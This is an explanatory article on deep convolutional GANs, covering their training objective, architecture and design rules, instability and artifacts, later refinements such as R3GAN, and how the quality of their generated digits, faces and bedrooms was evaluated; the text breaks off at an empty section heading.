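# Deep convolutional GANs: image synthesis and the evidence for structured latent spaces

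## What is a deep convolutional GAN, and what is its latent space?

A deep convolutional generative adversarial network, or DCGAN, is a pair of neural networks that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones of the same kind. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training improves each network against the other, and the trained generator can then produce any number of images. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced the design in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* and trained it on bedrooms, faces and everyday objects. They argued, mostly from experiments on the random input, that the generator had learned the structure of its subject rather than just memorizing the training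 pictures.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the adversarial method a year earlier. The paper had more than 85,000 citations when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave it a Test of Time award in 2024 (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have since taken over most image generation, but the adversarial method is still in use. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, built a simplified GAN that compares well with diffusion models on standard image sets. *ROAD* (October 2026) reported that an adversarial loss alone was enough to turn SDXL, a large text-to-image diffusion model, into a single-step generator.

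### The two networks and their game

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. To train it, a programmer chooses a way to score the network's output. Calculus then gives the direction to nudge each parameter to improve the score. Together, these directions are called the gradient, and training follows it in small steps, many thousands of times.

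The generator, $G$, takes a list of random numbers $z$ and returns an image $G(z)$. The discriminator, $D$, takes an image $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. The whole contest fits in one line:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

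The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Both terms have a maximum of zero, which the first reaches when the discriminator gives every real image a 1 and the second when it gives every generated image a 0. Training therefore adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's parameters to lower it. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to real images and 0.1 to fakes, $V$ is about −0.21. If it can't tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, $V$ drops to $-\log 4$, or about −1.39.

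Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $-\log 4$ is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best possible discriminator. For a fixed generator, that discriminator gives each image the value $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated images at that point. Substituting this into the formula gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. So in theory the generator's only optimal solution is to match the distribution of the real data.

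In practice, the generator's half of this formula works badly early in training, when the discriminator rejects its crude fakes with near certainty. The discriminator's last step uses a sigmoid to convert a raw score $a$ into a probability $D$. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, so at $D = 0.01$ the generator receives a gradient of size only 0.01 when it has most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has slope $1-D$, or 0.99 in the same situation. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, acknowledges that the change has no theoretical motive beyond keeping the gradient strong. With this change, the two networks no longer compete over a single score that one maximises and the other minimises.

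One training step, with the batch size of 128 that Radford and colleagues used, runs as follows.

1. The program draws 128 random inputs and runs them through the generator, which gives 128 fakes. It also picks 128 real images from the training set.
2. It runs both batches through the discriminator, computes the two averages in the formula, and moves the discriminator's parameters slightly in the direction that raises $V$. The generator stays as it is.
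3. It draws 128 fresh random inputs, generates images from them and scores them with the updated discriminator. It then traces the gradient of $\log D(G(z))$ back through the discriminator, into the pixels of the fakes and on into the generator, and moves only the generator's parameters.

Goodfellow and colleagues allow several discriminator updates for each generator update, but they used one, which takes the least computation. For the bedroom model, trained on about 3 million photographs, one pass through the data takes more than 20,000 of these paired updates.

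The generator never receives the training photographs as input. It learns about real bedrooms only through gradients from the discriminator, which Goodfellow gives as a reason why GANs resist copying. This makes copying harder but does not rule it out, because the discriminator's parameters may store details of particular photographs, and those details may reach the generator through the gradients.

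### From 100 numbers to a bedroom

The bedroom generator's input is a list of 100 numbers called the latent vector, $z$. "Latent" means hidden, and nothing in the training data corresponds to the vector directly. The program draws each vector from the prior, a probability distribution that the designers choose in advance and training never changes. Radford and colleagues used a uniform prior, in which every value within a set range is equally likely. The latent space is the set of all possible latent vectors. After training, the generator is a fixed function, so each point in this 100-dimensional space produces one particular image. Radford and colleagues reserved no coordinate for windows or wall colour, so any direction that corresponds to windows must have arisen during training. They base their case for learned structure on finding such directions.

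The generator uses convolutions to turn the 100 numbers into a picture. A convolution slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across a grid of numbers. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. The grid of outputs from one filter is called a feature map, and a layer with hundreds of filters produces hundreds of maps. The discriminator uses convolutions to shrink a photograph into smaller and smaller maps, while the generator uses them to enlarge its maps. The generator first turns the latent vector into many 4 by 4 feature maps, then applies four convolutions that each double the width and height, producing a 64 by 64 pixel colour image.

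A 64 × 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels × 3 colour channels). A generator with 100 inputs can produce only a small subset of all possible images, with at most 100 dimensions out of 12,288. Nearly all possible images look like static, so this restriction matters little as long as the subset includes images of bedrooms.

Mode collapse is a training failure in which the generator maps many latent vectors to the same few images. A mode is a region where real data cluster, such as one common type of room. The generator's loss scores each fake separately and contains no term for variety. If the discriminator gives its highest score to a pale room with a double bed, the generator can improve its own loss fastest by mapping every latent vector to that room. The discriminator then learns to reject the room, the generator shifts to another, and the cycle can repeat. Goodfellow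 writes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, with the generator producing many images that share the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog. Radford and colleagues also saw complete collapse in deep generators that lacked one of the ingredients of their final design.

### Why the 2015 design was needed

The first GANs produced handwritten digits and small faces fairly well, but Radford and colleagues described their results on photographs of ordinary scenes and objects as "noisy and incomprehensible". Convolutional networks already dominated image recognition, so an obvious remedy was to use them for both the generator and the discriminator. Earlier attempts to do this at larger sizes had failed, and Radford and colleagues also had difficulty with the architectures then common in image recognition.

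A few months before, in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) had worked around the problem with LAPGAN, a system that splits the job among several GANs. In the version for small photographs, the first GAN makes an image of only 8 by 8 pixels. The program enlarges this into a blurry image, a second GAN adds the missing detail, and these steps repeat until the image reaches full size. Fifteen volunteers looked at images from LAPGAN, from a plain GAN and from the real collection. They judged about 40% of LAPGAN's images to be real, compared with 10% of the plain GAN's.

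Denton and colleagues trained each level of LAPGAN separately and never trained a network to compare a finished picture with a real one. Radford and colleagues thought the objects looked wobbly, and blamed the noise that each level adds. LAPGAN is also harder to study for anyone interested in latent space, because every level takes its own random input. At the later levels that input is a plane of noise as large as the picture, so no single short vector describes the finished image. The DCGAN, whose third author, Soumith Chintala, had also worked on LAPGAN, makes the image in one pass from one vector. In his tutorial, Goodfellow credits it as the first GAN to produce high-resolution images in a single shot, when 64 by 64 pixels counted as high resolution.

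### Why the model cannot be graded directly

Many statistical models of images assign each image a likelihood, which measures how probable the image is under the model. Such models can be tested by checking whether they assign high likelihoods to real images held out of training. A GAN generates samples but has no formula for the probability of an image. Computing the likelihood of a photograph would require finding every latent vector that the generator maps to it and measuring how much the generator stretches or compresses space at each one. The standard formula for this requires an invertible generator whose input is as long as its output. With 100 inputs and 12,288 outputs, the generator meets neither condition. Almost every real photograph also lies slightly outside the set of images the generator can produce, where the model's density is zero.

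Researchers at first approximated a model's likelihood with the Parzen window estimate. They generated thousands of images, placed a small bump of probability around each, and measured how much of that probability fell on held-out images. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that this estimate is unreliable. On handwritten digits, a crude model that stores cluster averages scored 313, while real digits, which should have scored highest, scored 243.

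Even a true likelihood would not have shown whether the model generates good images. Theis and colleagues consider a perfect image model diluted until 99% of its output is white noise. Its log-likelihood falls by at most $\log 100$, about 4.61, while the gaps between rival models on 32 by 32 pixel images can run into the thousands, so the diluted model would still score well. Radford and colleagues cited this work when they left likelihood out of their assessment. They looked instead for signs of learning in the latent space and in the features of the two networks.

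In the theorem, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of all possible bedroom photographs. The program has only about 3 million of them, so the distribution it trains on gives equal weight to each of those photographs and none to any other image. A generator that scored perfectly on the training objective for that distribution would only reproduce training photographs at random.

Sinn and Rawat (2017) worked out a finite version in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*. If training uses at least as many latent vectors as there are images, the best generator, playing against the best discriminator, maps those vectors exactly onto the training images. The theorem doesn't constrain the images produced from any other latent vectors, so it doesn't imply that the generator copies everywhere, or guarantee that the points in between yield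 sensible new rooms.

Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, studied training over time in a simplified GAN that has no generator network and adjusts a probability density directly. The density first approaches the true distribution, then moves towards the training samples and ends there. If training stops at the best moment, the error shrinks with the number of samples $n$ as $n^{-1/6}$, so ten times the data cuts it by about a third. For a model that has memorised its samples, the error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If photographs filled all 12,288 dimensions, ten times the data would cut this error by about 0.02%.

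Other generative models face the same problem. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, point out that an image classifier can often fit its training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, whereas a generative model that fits its training data perfectly typically reproduces the training examples. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that the exact solution for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, also returns only training samples. If a DCGAN learned anything about bedrooms in general, it did so because its limited size, unfinished training and the built-in biases of convolution kept it from fully meeting its objective.

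### Three claims inside "it generalises"

People who say a generator generalises may mean any of three things. The face dataset used by Radford and colleagues, about 350,000 crops from web photographs of 10,000 people, can illustrate them.

The most modest claim is that the generator does not copy its training images. A generator that copies returns a training photograph, perhaps shifted by a few pixels or slightly recoloured, while one that does not copy produces faces that match no photograph in the collection. Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, use "generalize" in this sense, to mean producing unseen images. This is a low standard on its own, because a generator that outputs only static also meets it.

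A generator has good coverage if its images are as varied as the real ones. If one face in twenty in the collection belongs to somebody over seventy, a generator with good coverage produces varied old faces at about that rate, and can produce one close to an old face among the held-out images. A generator that produces only five hundred invented faces, all of them young, has poor coverage even though it copies nobody. The training score may not reveal this failure. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, showed that training can look successful while the generator's distribution is far from the real one, and *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) found this problem in well-regarded GANs. Coverage may itself have separate parts. In the simple linear models that Maillard and Goldt analyse, matching the bulk of the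 data is distinct from finding its main underlying factors (for photographs, things like lighting and pose), and a model can do one without the other.

The boldest claim is that the generator extrapolates beyond the variety in its training images. If every person with glasses in those images were a man, a generator that extrapolates could still draw a woman with glasses. It could also draw a head turned further to the side than in any training image. The training objective does not reward this. Because the real images show glasses only on men, the discriminator can treat a woman with glasses as a sign that an image is fake, and its gradient will then push the generator away from such images. If the generator produces one anyway, it does so because of how it combines what it has learned, despite the discriminator's score.

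## How is the network built, and why did it train more reliably?

Radford and colleagues' diagram of their bedroom generator shows five layers. The first multiplies the latent vector by a matrix of weights, which turns 100 numbers into 16,384, and arranges the result as 1,024 feature maps of 4 by 4 cells. The other four are convolutions that enlarge the grid using 5 by 5 filters. The number of maps falls as the grid grows, until the last layer outputs only the red, green and blue channels of the finished picture.

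| Layer | Output grid | Feature maps | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of the latent vector | 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 1,638,400 |
| Convolution 1 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 13,107,200 |
| Convolution 2 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 3,276,800 |
| Convolution 3 | 32 × 32 | 128 | 819,200 |
| Convolution 4 | 64 × 64 | 3 | 9,600 |

The number of weights in a convolution is the filter area times the number of input maps times the number of output maps. Convolution 1 has 5 × 5 × 1,024 × 512 weights, or about 13.1 million. The whole generator has about 18.9 million weights, plus a few thousand parameters for biases and normalisation.

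### Enlarging a grid with a convolution

An ordinary convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two cells at a time, so its output is half the width and height of its input. The generator has to enlarge its input instead, so it uses what Radford and colleagues call a fractionally strided convolution, now more often called a transposed convolution. This layer multiplies the whole filter by the value of one input cell and writes the scaled copy onto a larger grid. For the next input cell, it moves two cells along on the larger grid and does the same, adding the copies where they overlap.

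Lecture slides by Batra, at Georgia Tech, show a case in one dimension. The input is two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the filter is $x, y, z$. The output is $ax,\ ay,\ az + bx,\ by,\ bz$. That makes five numbers, and the layer crops one of them so that the output is exactly twice as long as the input. In general, with stride $s$, filter width $k$ and $c$ cropped cells,

$$n_{\text{out}} = s\,(n_{\text{in}} - 1) + k - c$$

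For convolution 1, this gives 2 × 3 + 5 = 11 cells, and cropping three of them leaves 8. The DCGAN in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses 4 by 4 filters and crops one cell from each side, which also gives 8.

One cell of the early 4 by 4 grid affects up to 61 by 61 pixels of the finished image, which is nearly all of it, while one cell of the later 32 by 32 grid affects only 5 by 5 pixels. The layout of a room therefore has to come from the early layers, and the last layer can add little beyond edges and texture.

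### The design rules

Radford and colleagues arrived at this design after "extensive model exploration" and summarised it in five rules. Three adapt ideas from image recognition, and the other two concern the activation function, a simple operation a network applies to each number between layers.

Radford and colleagues' first rule was to replace pooling with strided convolutions. Recognition networks of the time shrank their feature maps with fixed operations such as max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small block and discards the rest. Strided convolutions have weights, so each network can learn its own way of shrinking or enlarging its feature maps. The change may also help a GAN for a reason they don't give. Max pooling sends gradient back only to the cell that held the largest number, and the generator learns only from gradient that has passed through the discriminator.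 They reported no trial with pooling left in, so their work doesn't show how much this rule mattered.

Radford and colleagues tried alternatives to fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Going from the 4 by 4 grid to the 8 by 8 grid with such a layer would take 537 million weights, about 41 times as many as convolution 1 uses. Some recognition networks had replaced their final fully connected layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its mean. In a GAN, this made training more stable but slower. Radford and colleagues settled on a compromise that had no fully connected hidden layers and connected the highest convolutional features directly to the latent vector in the generator and to the output probability in the discriminator.

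The generator's hidden layers use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its output layer uses tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Radford and colleagues scaled the training images to the same range, and observed that a bounded output helped the generator cover the colours of those images sooner.

The discriminator uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero. The DCGAN paper reports only that this worked well, especially at higher resolution. The usual explanation is that a plain ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs and so passes no gradient back towards the generator, whereas a leaky ReLU still passes back a fifth of it.

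### Batch normalisation

The remaining rule was to use batch normalisation in both networks. For each feature map, the layer takes the values $x_i$ that the map produces across the current batch of images, computes their mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and replaces each value with

$$y_i = \gamma\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ like any other parameters. In a convolutional layer, the average runs over every position in the map for every image in the batch. With an 8 by 8 map and a batch of 128, that is 8,192 values.

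Without a correction such as batch normalisation, a layer that slightly shrinks or inflates its input passes the error to the next layer, and the errors multiply with depth. Gradients shrink or grow in the same way as they travel back through the layers. Radford and colleagues reported that batch normalisation was critical for getting deep generators to start learning, and that it stopped them from collapsing every sample to a single point.

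Because batch normalization computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over the whole batch, the image that the generator makes from a given latent vector during training depends slightly on the other 127 vectors in the batch. Radford and colleagues speculated that this noise helps a generator explore. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they got better results for both the DCGAN and a plain GAN after removing $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

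Applying batch normalisation to every layer made the samples oscillate and training unstable. Leaving it off the generator's output layer and the discriminator's input layer prevented this. The DCGAN paper does not explain why, but Goodfellow's 2017 tutorial says that the model can then learn the correct mean and scale of the data. Suppose the generator's bedrooms are all slightly too dark. If the discriminator normalised real and generated batches separately at its input, it would subtract each batch's average brightness and lose the one clue that the bedrooms were fake, so the generator would receive no signal to brighten them. Normalising the generator's output would cause a related problem, because every batch would have the same average colour and contrast whatever latent vectors it came from.

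### Training settings, and what the defaults did

Radford and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. They used Adam, an optimiser that steps along a running average of recent gradients and scales each step by their typical size. The running average is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta_1)\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the newest gradient and $\beta_1$ sets how slowly the old ones fade. Adam's recommended learning rate, 0.001, proved too high, so they used 0.0002. The recommended $\beta_1$ of 0.9 made training oscillate, and 0.5 helped to steady it.

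Lowering $\beta_1$ may have helped because gradients go out of date quickly in a GAN. A gradient from five steps ago still has 59% of the weight of the newest one at $\beta_1 = 0.9$, but only 3% at 0.5. Each old generator gradient was computed to fool a discriminator that has since changed. The DCGAN tutorial from PyTorch, a widely used software library, keeps the batch size of 128, the learning rate, the $\beta_1$ of 0.5 and the 100 latent numbers.

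Radford and colleagues described the effects of these choices in words, without scores. They compared batch normalisation on all layers with batch normalisation on most, global average pooling with a direct connection, and two values of $\beta_1$. They did not remove the rules one at a time from the finished design, so their evidence can't show how much each rule contributed. It does support the claim that the design as a whole trained on bedrooms, faces and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

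### The faults that remained

These design choices did not remove every instability. In longer training runs, some filters occasionally collapsed into what Radford and colleagues called "a single oscillating mode". After five passes through the bedroom photographs, the same noise textures appeared in several generated images, for example along the base boards of beds. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign of underfitting, meaning that the generator had not yet learned the data well enough.

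In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016), Odena, Dumoulin and Olah traced a faint checkerboard pattern in the output of many image generators, including the DCGAN, to overlap between scaled copies of the filter in the enlarging layers. When the stride doesn't divide the filter width evenly, some cells receive more copies than others. With a 5-wide filter and a stride of 2, neighbouring cells alternate between three copies and two. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive nine contributions and others four. Networks could learn weights that even this out, but in practice they rarely do so completely, and stacking several such layers often produces patterns at several scales. The pattern is strongest in vivid colours because a layer can produce the average colour with a constant but needs its filters to produce colours far from the average.

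Odena and colleagues found the checkerboard pattern in generators with random weights, before any training, so adversarial training could not be the cause. They then replaced the transposed convolutions with an enlargement step that copies each cell to its neighbours, followed by an ordinary convolution. Generators with transposed convolutions in the last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. Using one only in the last layer removed the four-pixel pattern, and using none removed both. A 4-wide filter, like the one in the textbook version, reduces the problem by making the overlap even, but the layer can still learn a checkerboard pattern.

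The discriminator can also contribute to checkerboard artifacts. Backpropagating through a strided convolution uses a transposed convolution, so some pixels receive much more gradient than their neighbours. In one GAN, a stride of 2 in the discriminator's first layer gave strong two-pixel patterns, and a stride of 1 gave very mild ones. Replacing pooling with strided convolutions therefore contributed to visible artifacts through both networks.

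### Why the game itself is unstable

Better layers do not solve a problem that comes from the training procedure. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that training a GAN requires finding a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither network can do better by changing alone. Gradient descent is designed to minimize a single function, so it may never settle when two networks are trained against each other.

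Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this to a GAN with two parameters. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator always outputs one number, $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any point $x$ the score $\psi x$. Near the equilibrium at $\theta = \psi = 0$, and with very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -c\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = c\,\theta$$

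with $c = 1/2$ for the original GAN loss. If $\theta$ starts above 0, $\psi$ grows and pushes it down. By the time $\theta$ reaches 0, $\psi$ is at its largest, so the generator overshoots and the same thing happens on the other side. The quantity $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes, and the pair circles the solution for ever. With real, finite steps, updating both networks at once makes the circle grow, and updating them in turn keeps it going round.

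Mescheder and colleagues studied a remedy called a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss that is larger when its score changes steeply around the data. The R1 version applies the penalty at real images, and R2 applies it at generated images. In the two-parameter GAN, either version changes the second equation to $d\psi/dt = c\theta - \gamma\psi$, where $\gamma$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. The new term acts like friction, and the circle becomes a spiral into the solution. For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution and the networks meet certain conditions.

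They also tested a small DCGAN without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. Training was stable with an R1 or R2 penalty but unstable without one. A network based on the DCGAN, with shortcut connections between layers and no batch normalisation, then learned to generate images of bedrooms at 256 by 256 pixels and faces at 1,024 by 1,024.

Batch normalisation may therefore have compensated for the lack of a stabiliser in the 2015 loss. Mescheder and colleagues suggest a possible partial explanation. Training can converge without a penalty if none of the features feeding the discriminator's last layer is a weighted sum of the others, and batch normalisation may help to keep the features varied in this way.

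### Which rules survived

Large comparisons published soon afterwards did little to settle the value of the individual rules. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses on one architecture similar to the DCGAN, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each loss on each dataset. It scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through a recognition network and compares the averages and spreads of the resulting features. Lower scores are better. Most losses reached similar scores after enough tuning, though on celebrity faces the tuned averages still ranged from 30 to 66. Changing the settings often affected the score more than changing the loss.

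Lucic and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so their study can't rank the design rules, but it does give some evidence about two choices. Adam's $\beta_1$ had no significant effect on small grey pictures of clothing, so the oscillation that Radford and colleagues saw at 0.9 may depend on the data or the network. The search could also turn batch normalisation in the discriminator on or off, and Lucic and colleagues kept both settings for most losses when they narrowed the search.

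In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared normalisation and regularisation methods on images of bedrooms and faces at 128 by 128 pixels, using deeper networks with shortcut connections. Adding batch normalisation to the discriminator made FID worse. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, improved FID and took less computation than a gradient penalty. No method fully removed the training instability.

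The fullest re-examination of the 2015 design is R3GAN, a simplified model that Huang and colleagues built in 2025. They began with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator from Nvidia, and removed its special features. They observed that the remaining network still resembled a DCGAN, and they listed the differences between the two and the problems that tend to arise when a modern GAN keeps the older choices.

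| DCGAN (2015) | Stripped StyleGAN2 | Result of keeping the 2015 choice |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient penalty | R1 penalty | Training often fails |
| Batch normalisation in both networks | No normalisation | Training often fails |
| Learning rate 0.0002, $\beta_1$ = 0.5 | Learning rate 0.00005, $\beta_1$ = 0 | Training often fails |
| Strided and transposed convolutions | Smooth (bilinear) resizing | Poorer images |
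| ReLU and tanh in the generator | Leaky ReLU, no tanh | Poorer images |

Leaky ReLU in the discriminator is the only activation rule that survived, and the generator now uses it too. Huang and colleagues do not list the ban on fully connected hidden layers among the differences. They object to batch normalisation because it makes the output for each image depend on the rest of the batch, while gradient penalties assume that the discriminator judges each image separately. They acknowledge that early GANs trained despite breaking these rules, and cite Mescheder and colleagues' explanation as a possible reason.

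R3GAN then changes the loss. In place of a separate score for each fake, the discriminator's score for a fake is compared with its score for a real image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,\,x}\big[f\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big], \qquad f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$$

Here $D$ is a raw score that can take any value. If the discriminator uses one boundary to separate all the real images from all the fakes, the original loss rewards the generator for pushing every fake just over it, even if the fakes all land in the same place. Pairing each fake with a real image keeps a boundary near every real image, which makes it harder for the generator to ignore part of the data.

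Huang and colleagues tested this on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 types. A small network with R1 alone diverged under either loss. With both R1 and R2, it trained stably and produced 693 of the types with the original loss and all 1,000 with the paired loss. In their comparison of published models, the DCGAN produced 99 types.

The R3GAN paper compared versions of the network on 256 by 256 pixel face images, giving each the same short training run. Stripping down StyleGAN2 raised its FID (lower is better) from 7.5 to 12.5, and the new loss reduced that only to 11.7. Replacing the old layers with modern convolutional blocks brought it to 7.05, so most of the recovery came from the architecture. The paper still credits the stable loss with making the new layers usable. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

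Some newer GANs have dropped convolution as well. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) builds both networks from transformer blocks, the design behind large language models, in which every patch of an image can exchange information with every other patch. To save computation, these networks work on compressed codes for images, which a separate network converts to and from pixels. The discriminator also evaluates rougher outputs from the generator's intermediate layers, whereas a DCGAN's discriminator receives only finished images.

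*Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) reports that a generator's intermediate outputs can each look realistic at their own size without successively refining one coherent picture. Its method adds a term to the generator's loss that aligns the outputs across sizes. These generators share almost none of the DCGAN's layers, but they still make an image in a single pass.

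## How good were its images of digits, faces and bedrooms?

Radford and colleagues trained DCGANs on three collections of photographs and one of handwritten digits. The bedrooms came from LSUN, a public collection of scene photographs with a little over 3 million bedroom pictures. They built the face collection themselves by searching the web for the names of 10,000 people born in the modern era, which gave them 3 million pictures. The names came from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. They ran a standard face detector on the pictures and kept the crops with high enough resolution, about 350,000 in all. For everyday objects, they shrank ImageNet's photographs and cropped them to 32 by 32 pixels. The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images.

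### What the samples looked like

The bedroom images are about the size of a desktop icon. Most are recognisable at a glance as rooms with a bed, and often a window, a lamp or a door. Closer up, small objects are smudged, and the same noise textures recur from room to room. Anyone can still check this, because the Old Models Foundation, an online archive of early image generators, has recovered the original bedroom weights and uses them to make new rooms from random seeds. The faces are also recognisable and vary in pose and expression, but many have lopsided features or hair that smears into the background.

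Radford and colleagues printed a page of ImageNet samples but did not discuss them. The following year, *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* reported that an unmodified DCGAN, trained on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, produced connected shapes with fairly natural colour and texture but no objects. After extensive changes to the network and its training, the samples had fur, eyes and noses, but these did not form plausible animals.

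The amount of data probably explains part of the gap between bedrooms and ImageNet. Denton and colleagues thought that LAPGAN did better on LSUN scenes than on smaller collections because they could train bigger networks with more photographs. But ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, several times more than the face collection, and the DCGAN still did worse on it than on faces. Variety seems to matter more, since ImageNet's photographs cover 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to household objects, while every face crop has eyes, nose and mouth in roughly the same arrangement.

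### The digit test

Radford and colleagues measured the quality of their generated digits with a nearest-neighbour classifier. This kind of classifier has no training phase; it stores labelled images and gives each new image the label of the closest stored image. If the stored images are generated, the classifier's accuracy on real digits depends on how good the generated digits are.

1. They set aside 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, which left 50,000.
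2. They trained a conditional DCGAN on these, meaning one that produces a digit of a requested class. For comparison, they did the same with a plain GAN, which has no convolutions and treats an image as an unordered list of pixels.
3. They generated labelled digits from each model, first 50,000 and then 10 million, and gave them to the classifier to store.
4. They ran the classifier on real digits and counted the errors.

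| Digits that the classifier stored | Error with 50,000 | Error with 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Real training digits | 3.1% | – |
| Plain GAN | 6.28% | 5.65% |
| DCGAN | 2.98% | 1.48% |
| InfiMNIST (real digits, shifted and bent by hand-written rules) | – | 2.6% |
| AlignMNIST (real digits, distorted in ways learned from the data) | – | 1.4% |

With 50,000 stored images, the DCGAN's digits were as useful as the real ones. The gap between error rates of 3.1% and 2.98% is about 12 digits in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance. To score this well, a generator must draw the right digit for each label and vary its digits enough that most real ones have a close match among them. The plain GAN failed at one or both, and using 200 times as many samples hardly improved its score.

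The fall to 1.48% shows that the generator produced useful digits that were not in the training set. If it had only reproduced its 50,000 training digits, the ten million samples would have been duplicates, which make no difference to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the error would have stayed near 3.1%. The new digits need not have differed much from real ones, because InfiMNIST also lowered the error just by shifting and bending real digits. The DCGAN did clearly better than those hand-designed distortions and about as well as the learned ones, which suggests that it had learned how handwriting varies around its training examples.

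This success does not carry over to faces and bedrooms. The test needs labels, and the face and bedroom generators had none. It also needs a good way to measure how close two images are. For small centred digits, comparing pixels finds the right label 97% of the time. In photographs, moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, and Radford and colleagues declined to run nearest-neighbour searches on theirs because small shifts so easily make them fail. The digits were also a much easier subject, with ten classes on a blank background. Later tests found large gaps in what a DCGAN can produce even on Stacked MNIST, a slightly harder version.

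### Training a classifier on generated photographs

Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, applied a similar idea to photographs. They replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a neural network, trained it only on generated images, and measured its accuracy on real ones. They tested a conditional DCGAN on 32 by 32 pixel photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They also tested SNGAN, a 2018 GAN that uses spectral normalisation.

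| Images used for training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 92.8% | 69.4% |
| SNGAN | 82.2% | 45.0% |
| DCGAN | 65.0% | 3.5% |

Guessing would score 1% on CIFAR-100, so the classifier learned almost nothing there from the DCGAN's images. On digits, training on SNGAN's images gave 99.0% accuracy, against 99.3% with real ones. Digits are easy enough for a good GAN to reproduce almost perfectly, so this result is little evidence of how good its photographs are.

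Low accuracy could mean that the generated images lack variety, that they look unrealistic, or that the generator mixes up its classes. To separate these causes, Shmelkov and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training a classifier on real photographs and applying it to generated ones. It assigned only 58.2% of the DCGAN's CIFAR-10 images, and 2.4% of its CIFAR-100 images, to their intended class. Poor variety can't be the whole explanation on CIFAR-100, since most of the images did not resemble their intended class. The CIFAR-10 results also suggested limited variety. The accuracy of classifiers trained on DCGAN images stopped rising after about 5,000 images, whereas in the digit test the extra millions of samples had halved the error.

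The bedroom and face models might have done better on such a test than the CIFAR models, because each had a single subject and far more images of it. But nobody can run the test on them directly, because they have no classes.

### What the discriminator learned

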